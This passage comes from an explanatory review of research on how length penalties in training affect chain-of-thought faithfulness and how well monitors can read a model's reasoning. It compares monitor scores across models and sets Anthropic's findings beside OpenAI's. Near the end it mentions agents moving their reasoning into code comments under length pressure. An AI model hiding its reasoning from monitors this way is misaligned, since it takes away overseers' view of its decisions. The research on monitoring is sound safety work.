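Results from models trained for brevity confirm that length is a poor guide. In the MATS study, penalised models were more faithful than the original model in answers of the same length. In the medical test, Olmo3-7B trained with L1's tightest budget wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with truncation, but the monitor scored 0.49 on Olmo3-7B and 0.83 on Qwen3-8B. The losses depended more on how much training had shortened a model's reasoning than on its final length.

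Even without a length penalty, longer reasoning can reveal more or less about how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's researchers found that shorter reasoning was more often faithful, while OpenAI found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. Both findings can be right, because at a fixed effort setting a model may write more when a question is difficult or a hint conflicts with its own answer, whereas raising the setting makes it write more about every question.

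OpenAI expects limits on length to affect monitorability because they give models an incentive to reason less. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length penalties among the reasons monitorability may decline, though this is a prediction rather than a measured result. OpenAI found little change in monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs, but does not say whether either run included a length penalty.

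The experiments that applied length pressure used models of at most 8 billion parameters and trained them only on mathematics. Larger models trained on many kinds of task may respond differently, especially if their rewards check for complete output. The evidence on shortcuts is even narrower and comes from one spelling text and two programming tasks. Neither the MATS researchers nor Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested agents on long tasks, where a penalty could have other side effects, such as reasoning in code comments, which Cursor found.
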